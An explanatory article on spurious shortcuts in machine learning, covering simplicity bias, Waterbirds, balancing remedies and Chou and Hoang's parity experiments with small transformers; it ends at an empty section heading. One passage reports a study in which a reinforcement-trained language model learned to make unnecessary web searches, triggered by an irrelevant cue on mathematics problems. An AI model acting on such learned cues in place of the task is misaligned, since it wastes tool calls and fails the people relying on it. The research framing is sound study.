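# Whether spurious shortcuts can improve out-of-distribution generalisation

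## Spurious shortcuts and why they are expected to do harm

A spurious shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in a machine-learning model's training data but not in other data. A common example is a model that recognises cows by the grass behind them, and so fails on a cow at the beach. Most researchers therefore treat shortcuts as defects to weaken or remove before training. However, Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, describe small networks that learned the rule that transfers to other data more often when a shortcut predicted the label well than when it predicted nothing.

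### How a model comes to rely on the background

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a picture into a probability for each possible label. A loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the correct labels. Classification usually uses cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so the loss is large for a confident mistake and near zero for a confident correct answer. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss over the training examples, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with a small random batch of examples at each step. Neither method takes account of why the network gives an answer, so the network can learn to rely on any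 feature that lowers the loss.

Suppose that the task is to tell cows from camels, and that the training set holds 1,000 pictures:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 450 | 50 |
| Camel | 50 | 450 |

The true rule is the relation between the animal's body and the label, which holds in every cell of the table and would hold in pictures from anywhere else. The shortcut is the background, which gives the right label in 900 pictures (grass for cow, sand for camel). These are the consistent examples. The other 100, cows on sand and camels on grass, are counterexamples. The spurious ratio, r, is the fraction of training examples that are consistent, here 0.9. At r = 0.5, each cell would hold 250 pictures and the background would not help predict the animal. This is the chance ratio for two equally common classes; for three it is 1/3. At r = 1, there are no counterexamples, so both rules fit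 every training label.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it later meets. Testing on 100 of these pictures set aside at random involves no shift, because about 90 of them will be consistent too. Out-of-distribution generalisation means accuracy on data where the mix has changed. In a shifted test set, the background is uninformative or points to the wrong animal. If a model looks only at the background, its accuracy on any set of pictures equals the spurious ratio of that set. It gets 450 + 450 of the 1,000 training pictures right, or 90%, but only 250 + 250 of a balanced set of 1,000, or 50%, and none of the counterexamples.

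| Model | Training pictures (r = 0.9) | Balanced pictures (r = 0.5) | Counterexamples only (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| True rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters most for interpreting experiments. A model that has learned nothing still gets half the counterexamples right by luck. To get them all wrong, it must use information about the label the wrong way round, which is why Chou and Hoang call a score near zero "the signature of shortcut reliance, not chance". The coin toss and the background model both score 50% on the balanced set, but they can be distinguished by splitting that set into groups, one for each combination of label and background. The background model scores 100% on two groups and 0% on the other two. The usual measure of the damage is therefore worst-group accuracy, the lowest score over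 the groups.

Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on the task as well as on the data. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if there is no causal link between the two variables. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning researchers seldom use this definition. They instead judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to unseen data, whether a person would use it, or whether it causes social harm. A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still generalise. For example, tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, but moonlight would predict tidal range fairly well. Experiments with shifted test sets measure generalisation, so moonlight would not count as spurious in them.

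The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates spurious correlations that already exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time on water) from those that data collection introduces, as when only the pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. It calls a correlation a "shortcut" only when a model uses it. Most authors use the word more loosely, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes "spurious" and "shortcut" as largely synonymous. The looser usage is convenient, but it means that a shortcut can be present in the data without a network relying on it.

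### The usual view

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the standard statement of this view in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They argued that failures that had looked unrelated were symptoms of one problem. Their examples included a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise a hospital's metal token on the X-ray, and a language model whose performance fell to chance once researchers removed superficial cues from the test. In their taxonomy, a shortcut rule fits the training data and passes a test drawn from the same distribution, but fails when the distribution changes.

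"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example with the same structure as the cows and camels. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network easily classified new images that followed this pattern. When the positions no longer matched the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it was still sorting by position. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this shortcut, since its images would have followed the same pattern as the training images.

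The usual explanation for why training settles on position when shape would work as well is simplicity bias, the tendency of SGD and its variants to find simple functions before complicated ones. Geirhos and colleagues add that once a simple predictor works, the cross-entropy loss is close to zero and does little to drive further learning. Earlier authors had credited simplicity bias with the good performance of neural networks on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) described its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly with that feature alone, and built datasets in which a simple and a complex feature both predicted the label. In one of them, MNIST-CIFAR, each image stacks a handwritten digit on a photograph. One class pairs a 0 with a car,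 and the other pairs a 1 with a truck.

The trained networks relied on the digit alone. Randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising the photographs made no difference. On synthetic data the bias persisted even when the simple feature was less predictive than the complex ones, and neither ensembles nor adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors) removed it. The MNIST-CIFAR result is an extreme case because r is exactly 1. The digit always matches the label, so a network can classify every training image correctly while ignoring the photograph.

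Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the table of cows and camels, the background has a predictivity of 0.9 and the animal's body a predictivity of 1. If predictivity alone determined which feature a network used, no network would rely on the background at any r below 1. To test the effect of availability, the researchers generated inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden features and scaled one of them up. The core feature indicated the label 90% of the time. When the shortcut indicated it only 85% of the time but was 64 times as large in the input, networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce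 it, and extra depth made it worse. A standard image network, ResNet-18, showed the same bias when availability meant the number of pixels an object covered.

Backgrounds and colours tend to be highly available in this sense. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) examines a set of coloured digits in which colour matches the label in 90% of images. It finds that the two directions of greatest variation in the raw pixels mostly carry colour, so the shortcut is prominent before training begins.

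Waterbirds, the best-known image benchmark for spurious shortcuts, shows how much harm they can do. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted birds from photographs onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A standard network reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on its worst group. On a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks had fitted nearly every training example, including those that contradicted the shortcut.

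A shortcut can also do damage by letting a large network use the background for the 900 consistent pictures and memorise the 100 exceptions one by one. The network then has perfect training accuracy but has learned nothing that helps it with a new cow on sand. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this pattern when they varied model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. On the celebrity faces, their smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%, even though the training objective gave extra weight to the rare groups. In their simulations, the harm from size grew with r and disappeared at r = 0.5.

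### What later work has refined

There is evidence that networks can learn the features needed for the true rule even when a shortcut is present, which weakens the strong claim that shortcuts stop them from learning that rule. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different spurious ratios (r). Worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% at r = 0.5 to 73.8% at r = 0.95 and 38.4% at r = 1, much as the usual view predicts. But all three networks scored about 94% on birds against a plain grey background. They had learned features that identified the bird, but their final layer gave too much weight to the background.

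These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so they may have learned some bird features before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. At ratios of 0.95 and 0.99, a simple classifier could recover the complex feature from the network's internal activity almost as well as without the shortcut. At a ratio of 1, this still worked for the easier pairings of images, but less well for digits paired with photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) casts doubt on that exception. It reports, from a spectral analysis of networks trained on the digit-and-photograph task, that they do generally respond to the photograph.

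The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as an ideal compressor, which picks the rule with the lowest total cost

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D the number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A shortcut has a small L and a larger D. It is therefore the cheaper choice until N reaches the difference in L divided by the difference in D.

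If we assume, purely for illustration, that the true rule for telling cows from camels takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the background rule, we can calculate when the true rule gives the shorter total description. At r = 0.9, a background rule does best by giving its answer with 90% confidence. Encoding the labels then takes an average of 0.469 bits a picture, while the true rule needs none. The shortcut therefore gives the shorter description up to 1,000 / 0.469, or about 2,130 pictures. At r = 0.99, it needs only 0.081 bits a picture, and the crossover rises to about 12,400 pictures. At r = 0.5, the background gives no information about the label, and the crossover comes at 1,000. By this reckoning, a stronger shortcut always delays the switch to the true rule, and the switch comes soonest with balanced data. However, the calculation compares only finished solutions and leaves out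 how gradient descent gets from one to another.

Marty and colleagues also describe how simplicity bias can protect a model. With enough data, the best predictor on the training distribution may be a complicated one that infers where a picture came from and then exploits quirks specific to that source. A preference for simple rules delays learning this predictor. The choice of optimiser has a similarly mixed effect. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more even rates, on digit images with an added spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. So a bias towards the dominant feature does harm only when that feature is spurious.

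### The standard remedies

Subsampling discards consistent examples until all groups are the same size, which in the table of cows and camels leaves 50 pictures in each cell and 200 in all. Reweighting keeps every picture but divides its loss by its group's share of the data, so a cow on sand counts nine times as much as a cow on grass. Worst-group training, whose best-known form is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss. Retraining the last layer keeps the features a network has learned and refits only its final weights, using a small set of data in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

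Subsampling and reweighting both balance the data by moving r, or its weighted equivalent, towards the chance ratio. The usual argument for balancing assumes that a shortcut competes with the true rule and never helps a network find it.

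## What it means for a shortcut to help a model learn

Researchers can test whether a shortcut helps a network learn by comparing two sets of training runs. Both sets use the same network design, number of training examples, length of training and shifted test set, but they differ in the spurious ratio, r. In one set, r equals the chance ratio, so the shortcut carries no information about the label. In the other, r is above or below the chance ratio. If the second set does better on the shifted test, the correlation between the shortcut and the label has helped.

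In the cows and camels example, this means training some networks on 1,000 pictures at r = 0.5 and others on 1,000 pictures at r = 0.9, then testing all of them on new pictures whose backgrounds do not predict the animal. Chou and Hoang use the same method with sequences of numbers. They train every network on 16,384 sequences for 15,000 epochs (passes through the data), then test it on the same 2,048 counterexamples. One of their network designs never learned the true rule at r = 0.5 but learned it in 77% of runs at r = 0.9.

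A test set made up entirely of counterexamples works when r is above the chance ratio, because a network that follows the shortcut gets them all wrong. With two classes and r = 0.1, the same test would be misleading. The background would suggest the wrong animal in 900 of the 1,000 training pictures, so a network could learn the reversed rule, that grass means camel, and get every counterexample right without using any features of the animal. Adding consistent pictures to the test would reveal this, because the reversed rule fails on all of them.

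### Chance, speed and final accuracy

Networks start from random weights and are usually trained on examples in random order, so two runs with identical settings can end very differently. A correlation may therefore help by making a run more likely to find the true rule. Chou and Hoang measure this probability by repeating each of their main settings with 30 random seeds, checking the network every 100 epochs, and counting a run as a success if it ever classifies all 2,048 test examples correctly. Average accuracy would be harder to interpret, because an average of 75% could mean that half the runs reached 100% while the rest stayed at 50%, or that every run stopped at 75% and none learned the rule.

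A correlation may also make learning faster. This is hard to distinguish from making the model more likely to learn the rule at all, because every experiment stops at some point. A network that would have found the rule after 20,000 epochs counts as a failure if training ends at 15,000.

Comparing only the successful runs can also make a shortcut appear to slow learning when it doesn't. Suppose that 2 runs out of 10 succeed on balanced data, both after 1,000 epochs. With the shortcut, 3 runs succeed after 1,000 epochs and 5 more after 5,000. The median time to success rises from 1,000 to 5,000 epochs, even though at least as many runs have succeeded with the shortcut at every point in training. A fair comparison of speed counts successes at fixed times and includes failed runs in the total.

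Accuracy at the end of training matters most to anyone who wants to use the network, and the success rate doesn't always reflect it. In one variation, Chou and Hoang strengthened weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. At r = 0.9, 21 of 30 runs still reached 100% on the test, but 15 of those later went back to relying on the shortcut. The success rate was therefore 70%, although only 20% of the runs kept the rule.

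### The choice of baseline

When the size of the training set is fixed, raising r reduces the number of counterexamples. Going from r = 0.5 to r = 0.9 cuts them from 500 to 100 in a set of 1,000 pictures, and from 8,192 to about 1,638 in Chou and Hoang's data. The networks trained at r = 0.9 therefore have less direct evidence against the shortcut. If they still do better, the result is more surprising than the change in r alone suggests.

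One could instead hold the number of counterexamples fixed, comparing a set of 900 consistent pictures and 100 counterexamples with a set of 100 of each. A developer faces this choice when deciding whether to discard consistent pictures to balance the data. However, the unbalanced set is five times as large. Its 800 extra pictures are correctly labelled and show real cows and camels, so they could teach a network about the animals' bodies even if the background correlation were only harmful.

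A third option is to remove the feature, for example by cutting out each animal and placing it on plain grey. This differs from balancing, because in a balanced set the backgrounds still vary, and a network can still use them to memorise individual pictures. The following success rates are invented, but they show how much the verdict can depend on the baseline:

| Training set | Runs that find the true rule |
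|---|---|
| 900 consistent pictures, 100 counterexamples | 60% |
| 500 consistent pictures, 500 counterexamples | 20% |
| 100 consistent pictures, 100 counterexamples | 5% |
| 1,000 pictures on plain grey | 90% |

The correlation helps compared with 500 of each. But the background harms learning compared with plain grey, and the correlation offsets only part of that harm. If the unbalanced set had scored 10%, the correlation would look harmful compared with 500 of each and helpful compared with 100 of each.

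Algebra in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) also shows the difference between an uninformative feature and an absent one. The paper studies linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The true target is a weighted sum of the core features, without noise, and the spurious feature is a different weighted sum of the same core features. There are fewer training examples than core features, so many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and training selects the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. The paper compares a full model, which receives the spurious feature, with a core model, which does not.

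In one of Khani and Liang's examples, the spurious feature equals 1 in both training examples, while the target is 1 in one and 0 in the other, so the feature carries no information about the target. The full model still gives it a weight of 1/3, because this allows smaller weights on the other features. On two test examples with the same feature and target values as the training examples, the full model predicts −1/3 both times and the core model predicts 0. Their mean squared errors are 0.94 and 0.5, so removing an uninformative feature can reduce error. Khani and Liang also prove that for any values of the spurious feature and the target, unless the target is a multiple of the feature, some core features make the full model more accurate and others make the core model more accurate.

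The most direct baseline for testing whether a correlation helps is the chance ratio at equal data size, because it keeps the feature in the input and changes only how well the feature predicts the label. The other baselines are useful for practical questions about discarding data or editing inputs.

### Gains and losses that come from using the feature

Khani and Liang's main result is that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy. This is not evidence that the feature's correlation with the label helped the model find the true rule. Their simplest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and a target of 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature is z₁ + αz₂, for a fixed number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its spurious feature is 1 and its target is 2.

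The core model has no information about z₂ and gives it no weight, so it predicts 2z₁. The full model can fit the same example with a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on the spurious feature. The squares of those weights add up to 2 instead of 4, so training prefers them. Its prediction is

z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂.

If α is 1.5, the full model gives z₂ nearly the correct weight of 2, although no training example contained information about that weight. If α is −1, the full model's weight is further from 2 than the core model's. The spurious feature helps whenever α lies between 0 and 4.

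This comes close to the claim, because the gain can appear on test data where z₂ varies much more than in training. But the gain relies on the spurious feature keeping its exact relation to z₁ and z₂ at test time. If someone can set the feature to the worst value within a permitted range, the full model always does worse than the core model. The example also compares a model that has the feature with one that lacks it, so it does not isolate the effect of r.

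In their experiments with neural networks, Khani and Liang used only 1,000 labelled examples, to keep the data scarce. One task was to name the left digit in a pair of handwritten digits. The right digit was the same in 90% of pairs, and the full model received its label as an extra input. Averages over 50 runs were:

| | All pairs | Same digit | Different digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.7% | 96.6% | 53.4% |
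| Core model | 92.1% | 94.8% | 64.1% |

Removing the extra input lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points but raised accuracy on the counterexamples by almost 11 points. The same pattern appeared with the celebrity faces when the task was to recognise lipstick and the spurious feature was earrings. Removal lowered average accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5% but raised accuracy on people with earrings and no lipstick from 33.3% to 59.1%. The losses came from groups in which earrings predicted lipstick correctly. On the paired digits, the gap between the full and core models shrank with more training data, as the theory predicts.

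Khani and Liang also trained a core model to imitate the full model's answers on 50,000 unlabelled photographs. It averaged 83.2% and scored 58.7% on people with earrings and no lipstick. A model that never receives the feature can therefore gain some of the full model's advantage, but this does not show that a higher r would have helped.

The average losses in these experiments occurred on test data with the same mix of groups as the training data. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) explain theoretically why reliance on a shortcut can accompany better performance on such data. In their model, half of each input is a core feature, such as the boat in a photograph, and the other half is a spurious one, such as the blue background. The label is a weighted sum of the values in the core half, plus noise. They use ridge regression, which minimises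 the squared error on the training examples plus a penalty, λ, times the sum of the squared weights.

To measure reliance on the background, Bombari and Mondelli replace the core half of an input with that of an unrelated input and calculate the covariance, C, between the model's output and the original label. If the model ignores the background, C is zero. With no penalty and enough examples, C is zero on average. A penalty on the sum of squared weights favours splitting weight between correlated numbers. In the extreme case, where a core number and a background number are always equal, a weight of 1/2 on each predicts as well as a weight of 1 on the core number and reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 1/2.

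A moderate penalty also makes the model less sensitive to noise, which improves its predictions on new data from the training distribution. Bombari and Mondelli's Proposition 5.3 combines the two effects. If the core numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and there are many more examples than input dimensions, the value of λ that minimises test loss lies in a range where C is positive and still rising. The model that predicts best on new data from the training distribution therefore relies on the background to some extent. Their experiments with 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks showed a similar relation. When the background was easier to learn, C was higher and test loss was lower.

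The benefit does not carry over when boats and backgrounds vary independently. If outputs and labels have mean zero and variance one, the average squared error on such data is at least

2 − 2√(1 − C²).

This lower limit is 0 when C = 0, 0.4 when C = 0.6 and 0.8 when C = 0.8. Relying more on the background therefore raises the model's smallest possible error on shifted data.

### Gains on shifted data without a better grasp of the rule

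A spurious feature can raise accuracy even on shifted data if the model changes how it uses the feature. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes a way to do this without labels from the shifted data. In its simplest experiment, a stable feature matches the label 75% of the time in every dataset. An unstable feature matches it 95% of the time in one training set and 70% in another, but only 10% in the test set. An ordinary network relied on the unstable feature and scored 9.9% on the test set, while a method that used only the stable feature scored 74.9%.

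A feature that predicts the wrong label 90% of the time is very informative once one knows to reverse its predictions. It is difficult to discover this without labels. The method uses the stable feature's predictions as provisional labels for the test data, then checks how often the unstable feature agrees with them.

Suppose the unstable feature matches the true label in a fraction a of cases, and the provisional labels are right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, the two agree in a fraction 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) of cases. An observed agreement of 30% then gives a = 0.1, so the feature needs reversing. After this kind of correction, the combined model scored 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%. On coloured digits, the adaptation raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it added only two to three points.

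In these experiments, the correlation in the training data did not help the network learn the true rule. The part of the model that used the stable feature scored 74.7% before the adaptation, about the same as the method that ignored the unstable feature. All the later gain came from using the unstable feature again on the test data. If that feature became random there, the gain would disappear, whereas a network that had learned the true rule with the help of a shortcut should keep its accuracy.

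Another way to gain from spurious features is to use so many of them that their errors cancel. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found this while studying WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of an image model and a fine-tuned copy (one trained further on a particular task). Across five shifted versions of ImageNet, mean accuracy was 58.1% for the original model, 53.8% for the fine-tuned copy and 63.0% for the averaged model. The researchers were surprised that the averaged model correctly classified many images that both of the others got wrong, which they called "FalseFalseTrue" cases.

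To see how two wrong answers can make a right one, consider a brown dog on grass. In the training data, cows stood on grass and camels had brown fur. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and its fur:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each model gives its highest score to a different wrong animal, but both give some support to the dog, so the dog has the highest average score.

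Lin and colleagues also calculated how large the effect could be in an idealised task with three classes. Each model uses two features that always indicate the right class and three spurious ones, and the models have no features in common. On shifted data, each spurious feature has a probability p of losing its link with the label and pointing to a class at random. The accuracy of one model is 1 − p³/9. For the average of the two models' outputs, it is

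1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729.

At p = 0.9, these are 91.9% and 97.3%. The researchers then trained two networks on digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches, all of which predicted the label in training. At p = 0.7, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% separately and 78.6% together. At p = 0.9, they scored 26.0% and 26.6% separately and 29.3% together. With only one coloured patch, combining the networks helped little because both had learned the same shortcut.

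The number and variety of the spurious features matter here, whereas the claim about r concerns a single network and a single feature. The comparison also includes no model trained without the coloured patches, so it cannot show that the patches helped. Averaging two models' outputs can turn two wrong predictions into a right one (FalseFalseTrue) only if there are at least three classes. With only cows and camels, if both models score the wrong animal higher, their average does too. Chou and Hoang's result, which used two classes and single networks, must therefore have another cause.

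### Shortcuts that appear alongside competence

A model can also develop a shortcut and a real skill together without the shortcut producing the skill. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a language model that could search the web or run Python code. The researchers trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. In some runs, they added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a tag resembling a web-index entry. They then added the same cue to mathematics problems, where web search was no use.

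The tag raised the share of searches from 0.9% to 40.1% on a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder problems. When the researchers instead attached code-related cues to the mathematics problems during training, the model did not learn a comparable habit of running Python on factual questions. The two halves of the training data were the same size, and each cue matched its half perfectly, so the strength of the correlation could not explain the difference.

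However, the model had improved only on factual questions, where its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% over 30 training steps. Its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues concluded that a model forms this kind of shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. To check that the wording of the cues was not responsible, they swapped the cues between the two tasks. Search-related cues on mathematics problems produced no clear shortcut. Code-related cues on factual questions raised the rate of unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, so a cue's meaning seems to matter too.

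In Yang and colleagues' explanation, the model's skill at using search allowed it to attach the cue to search. The skilled behaviour and the shortcut occurring together is therefore not enough to show that the shortcut helped. Their results also give little sign of a benefit. When they penalised unnecessary tool calls, the extra searches almost disappeared, and accuracy on mathematics stayed level or improved.

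Among training examples with the cue, they also varied the fraction that required a search, which is close to varying r. On the harder mathematics problems with the cue present, accuracy was 52.6% at a fraction of 50%, 59.8% at 70%, 55.6% at 90% and 48.8% at 100%. The rise at 70% could be a real benefit, but the model made almost no unnecessary searches at that setting, and each figure comes from a single training run. It would take many more runs to distinguish the rise from chance.

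### When the shortcut is an ingredient of the true rule

The shortcuts so far, such as the grass behind a cow, have used information that the true rule doesn't need. In Chou and Hoang's experiments, one shortcut uses a number that the true rule also needs. The true rule is whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. In the sequence 3, 8, 12, 5, 17, the sum is 45 and the largest number is 17, so both are odd and the shortcut gives the right answer. Changing the 3 to a 4 makes the sum even but leaves the largest number odd, so the shortcut fails. Working out whether the sum is odd or even still requires the 17.

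Language has many features of this kind. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a film review, from features whose effect depends on the context, such as the word "not". A model that treats "not" as a sign of a negative review will misread "not bad", but it needs the word to understand "not good". In their terms, the negation is necessary but not sufficient for the right prediction, so they argue that even an ideal model must rely on it, though punctuation should not affect the model.

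The largest number is arguably not a spurious feature. It helps to cause the label, since changing 17 to 18 always changes whether the sum is odd or even. It also meets two of the standards that Bell and Wang found researchers applying, because it is relevant to the task and a person would use it. The usual remedies for spurious features make less sense here. A picture of a cow still shows a cow without its background, but removing the largest number from the sequence changes the sum. Training a network to ignore the feature would prevent it from learning the rule. On this view, Chou and Hoang have shown that a network can learn a calculation more easily when part of the calculation predicts the answer, but not that an irrelevant background would have the same effect.

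The opposing case is that the correlation in the training data is spurious by Bell and Wang's standard of generalisation, even though the largest number itself belongs in the calculation. The largest number matches the sum in about half of randomly drawn sequences. It matches in 90% of the training sequences only because the researchers selected them that way. A network that learned to answer from the largest number alone would get every counterexample wrong, just as a network that looked only at grass would.

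*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses a stricter proposal, that every simple correlation between a single input feature, such as a word, and the label is spurious in a language task. By that standard, good data would make each feature uninformative by itself, and a sequence task at r = 0.5 comes close to this for the largest number. The paper contrasts the proposal with a causal definition like the one used in statistics. The causal definition does not settle whether the correlation is spurious here, because the largest number does affect the sum, but the strength of the correlation comes from selection.

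It seems best to judge the feature and the correlation separately. The largest number is a legitimate part of the rule, but its 90% agreement with the label is spurious because it disappears in the shifted test. Chou and Hoang's result is therefore a case of a spurious correlation helping, and it is relevant to balancing, which changes correlations whatever their cause. It is weaker evidence about features outside the rule, such as backgrounds and hospital tokens. Their other shortcut, the first number in the sequence, has the same limitation because it also enters the sum.

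Using an ingredient of the true rule as the shortcut also restricts the choice of baseline, because researchers cannot remove the largest number and leave the rule unchanged. A separate marker next to each sequence that matches the label in 90% of training examples would avoid this problem. Researchers could make the marker uninformative or remove it without changing the sum. If networks still found the rule more often at r = 0.9 than with an uninformative marker or no marker, the benefit could not depend on the shortcut being part of the rule.

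## The number-sequence experiment in which a shortcut led to the true rule

Chou and Hoang's July 2026 paper gives the most direct evidence that raising r can make a network more likely to find the true rule. The task is small enough to work by hand, and the networks are small enough that the researchers trained each design dozens of times from different random starts.

### The task and the networks

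Each input is a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is the parity of their sum. In the sequence 6, 13, 2, 9, 11, the sum is 41, so the label is "odd". The largest-number shortcut gives the right answer because 13 is odd, but the first-number shortcut gives the wrong one because 6 is even. Chou and Hoang tested the two shortcuts in separate experiments, so this sequence would be a consistent example in the largest-number experiment and a counterexample in the first-number experiment.

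The sum is the shortcut number plus the other four, so the shortcut is right exactly when the other four add up to an even number. If the shortcut is the largest number, the other four are 6, 2, 9 and 11, which add up to 28, so it is right. Changing the 9 to a 10 makes that total 29, and the shortcut fails. In a training set with r = 0.9, the other four numbers therefore have an even sum 90% of the time.

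Parity is a hard rule to learn because a partial calculation gives no information about the answer. Someone who sees four of the five numbers in a randomly drawn sequence still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity of the sum, because the fifth number is as likely to be odd as even. With a shortcut at r = 0.9, a single number predicts the answer nine times out of ten.

Of the 16,384 training sequences, 8,192 were counterexamples at r = 0.5, about 4,915 at r = 0.7 and about 1,638 at r = 0.9. Besides the 2,048 test counterexamples, the researchers set aside 2,048 consistent examples.

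The networks were transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer turns each number in the sequence into a list of values. Its attention heads then let each position draw on information from the others, and a second layer can use the results of the first. Chou and Hoang compared four designs, with one or two layers and one or two heads per layer. They trained them all with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight and applies weight decay. The main results use a weight decay of 0.1, and a second set uses 0.4.

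Each combination of design, ratio and weight decay had 30 random seeds and 15,000 epochs of training. Below, a run counts as a success if it classified every test counterexample correctly at least once, even if it later misclassified some.

### The main result

With the largest number as the shortcut and a weight decay of 0.1, these were the successes out of 30:

| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
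|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

In the largest design, the network had no successes at r = 0.5 and 23 at r = 0.9, where the shortcut was stronger. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this gap, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate has an upper limit of about 12% at r = 0.5 and a lower limit of about 58% at r = 0.9.

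The smallest design showed the opposite pattern, finding the rule in a third of the balanced runs and in none of the runs at r = 0.9, as the usual view of shortcuts would predict. If r made no difference, a split as uneven as 10 to 0 would arise less than once in a thousand repetitions. Chou and Hoang conclude that a network needs enough capacity to benefit from imbalance, and that below some threshold it gets stuck on the shortcut. They suggest that the shortcut and the true rule compete for the same weights in a one-layer network, while a second layer leaves room for both.

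In the balanced column, however, successes fall from 10 in the smallest network to 0 in the largest, so added capacity made the rule harder to find when the shortcut was uninformative. How large the benefit looks therefore depends on the design. In the two-layer, two-head network, r = 0.9 raised the success rate from 0% to 77%. If the best design is chosen at each ratio, the rate rises from 33% to 77%.

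At the higher weight decay, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in 1, 17 and 21 runs at the three ratios, and the two-layer, one-head network succeeded in 2, 7 and 15. One-layer, one-head networks never succeeded, even on balanced data. Many of the 21 successes were short-lived, which considerably weakens the comparison.

### A different shortcut

When the first number was the shortcut, the two-layer networks gave much the same result:

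| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| One layer, two heads | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 20 | 23 |

A network must compare sizes to use the largest number as a shortcut, whereas the first number is always in the same place. The benefit in two-layer networks therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to finding the largest number.

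The one-layer rows do not fit a simple threshold. With two heads, successes rose from 1 to 10 at a moderate correlation (r = 0.7) but fell back to 1 at a strong one (r = 0.9). Capacity may thus affect how strong a shortcut can become before it traps a network, rather than whether a shortcut can help. At a weight decay of 0.4, however, the one-layer networks succeeded in only 2 of 180 runs, so their gain at r = 0.7 also depends on the training settings.

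### Three classes and ratios below chance

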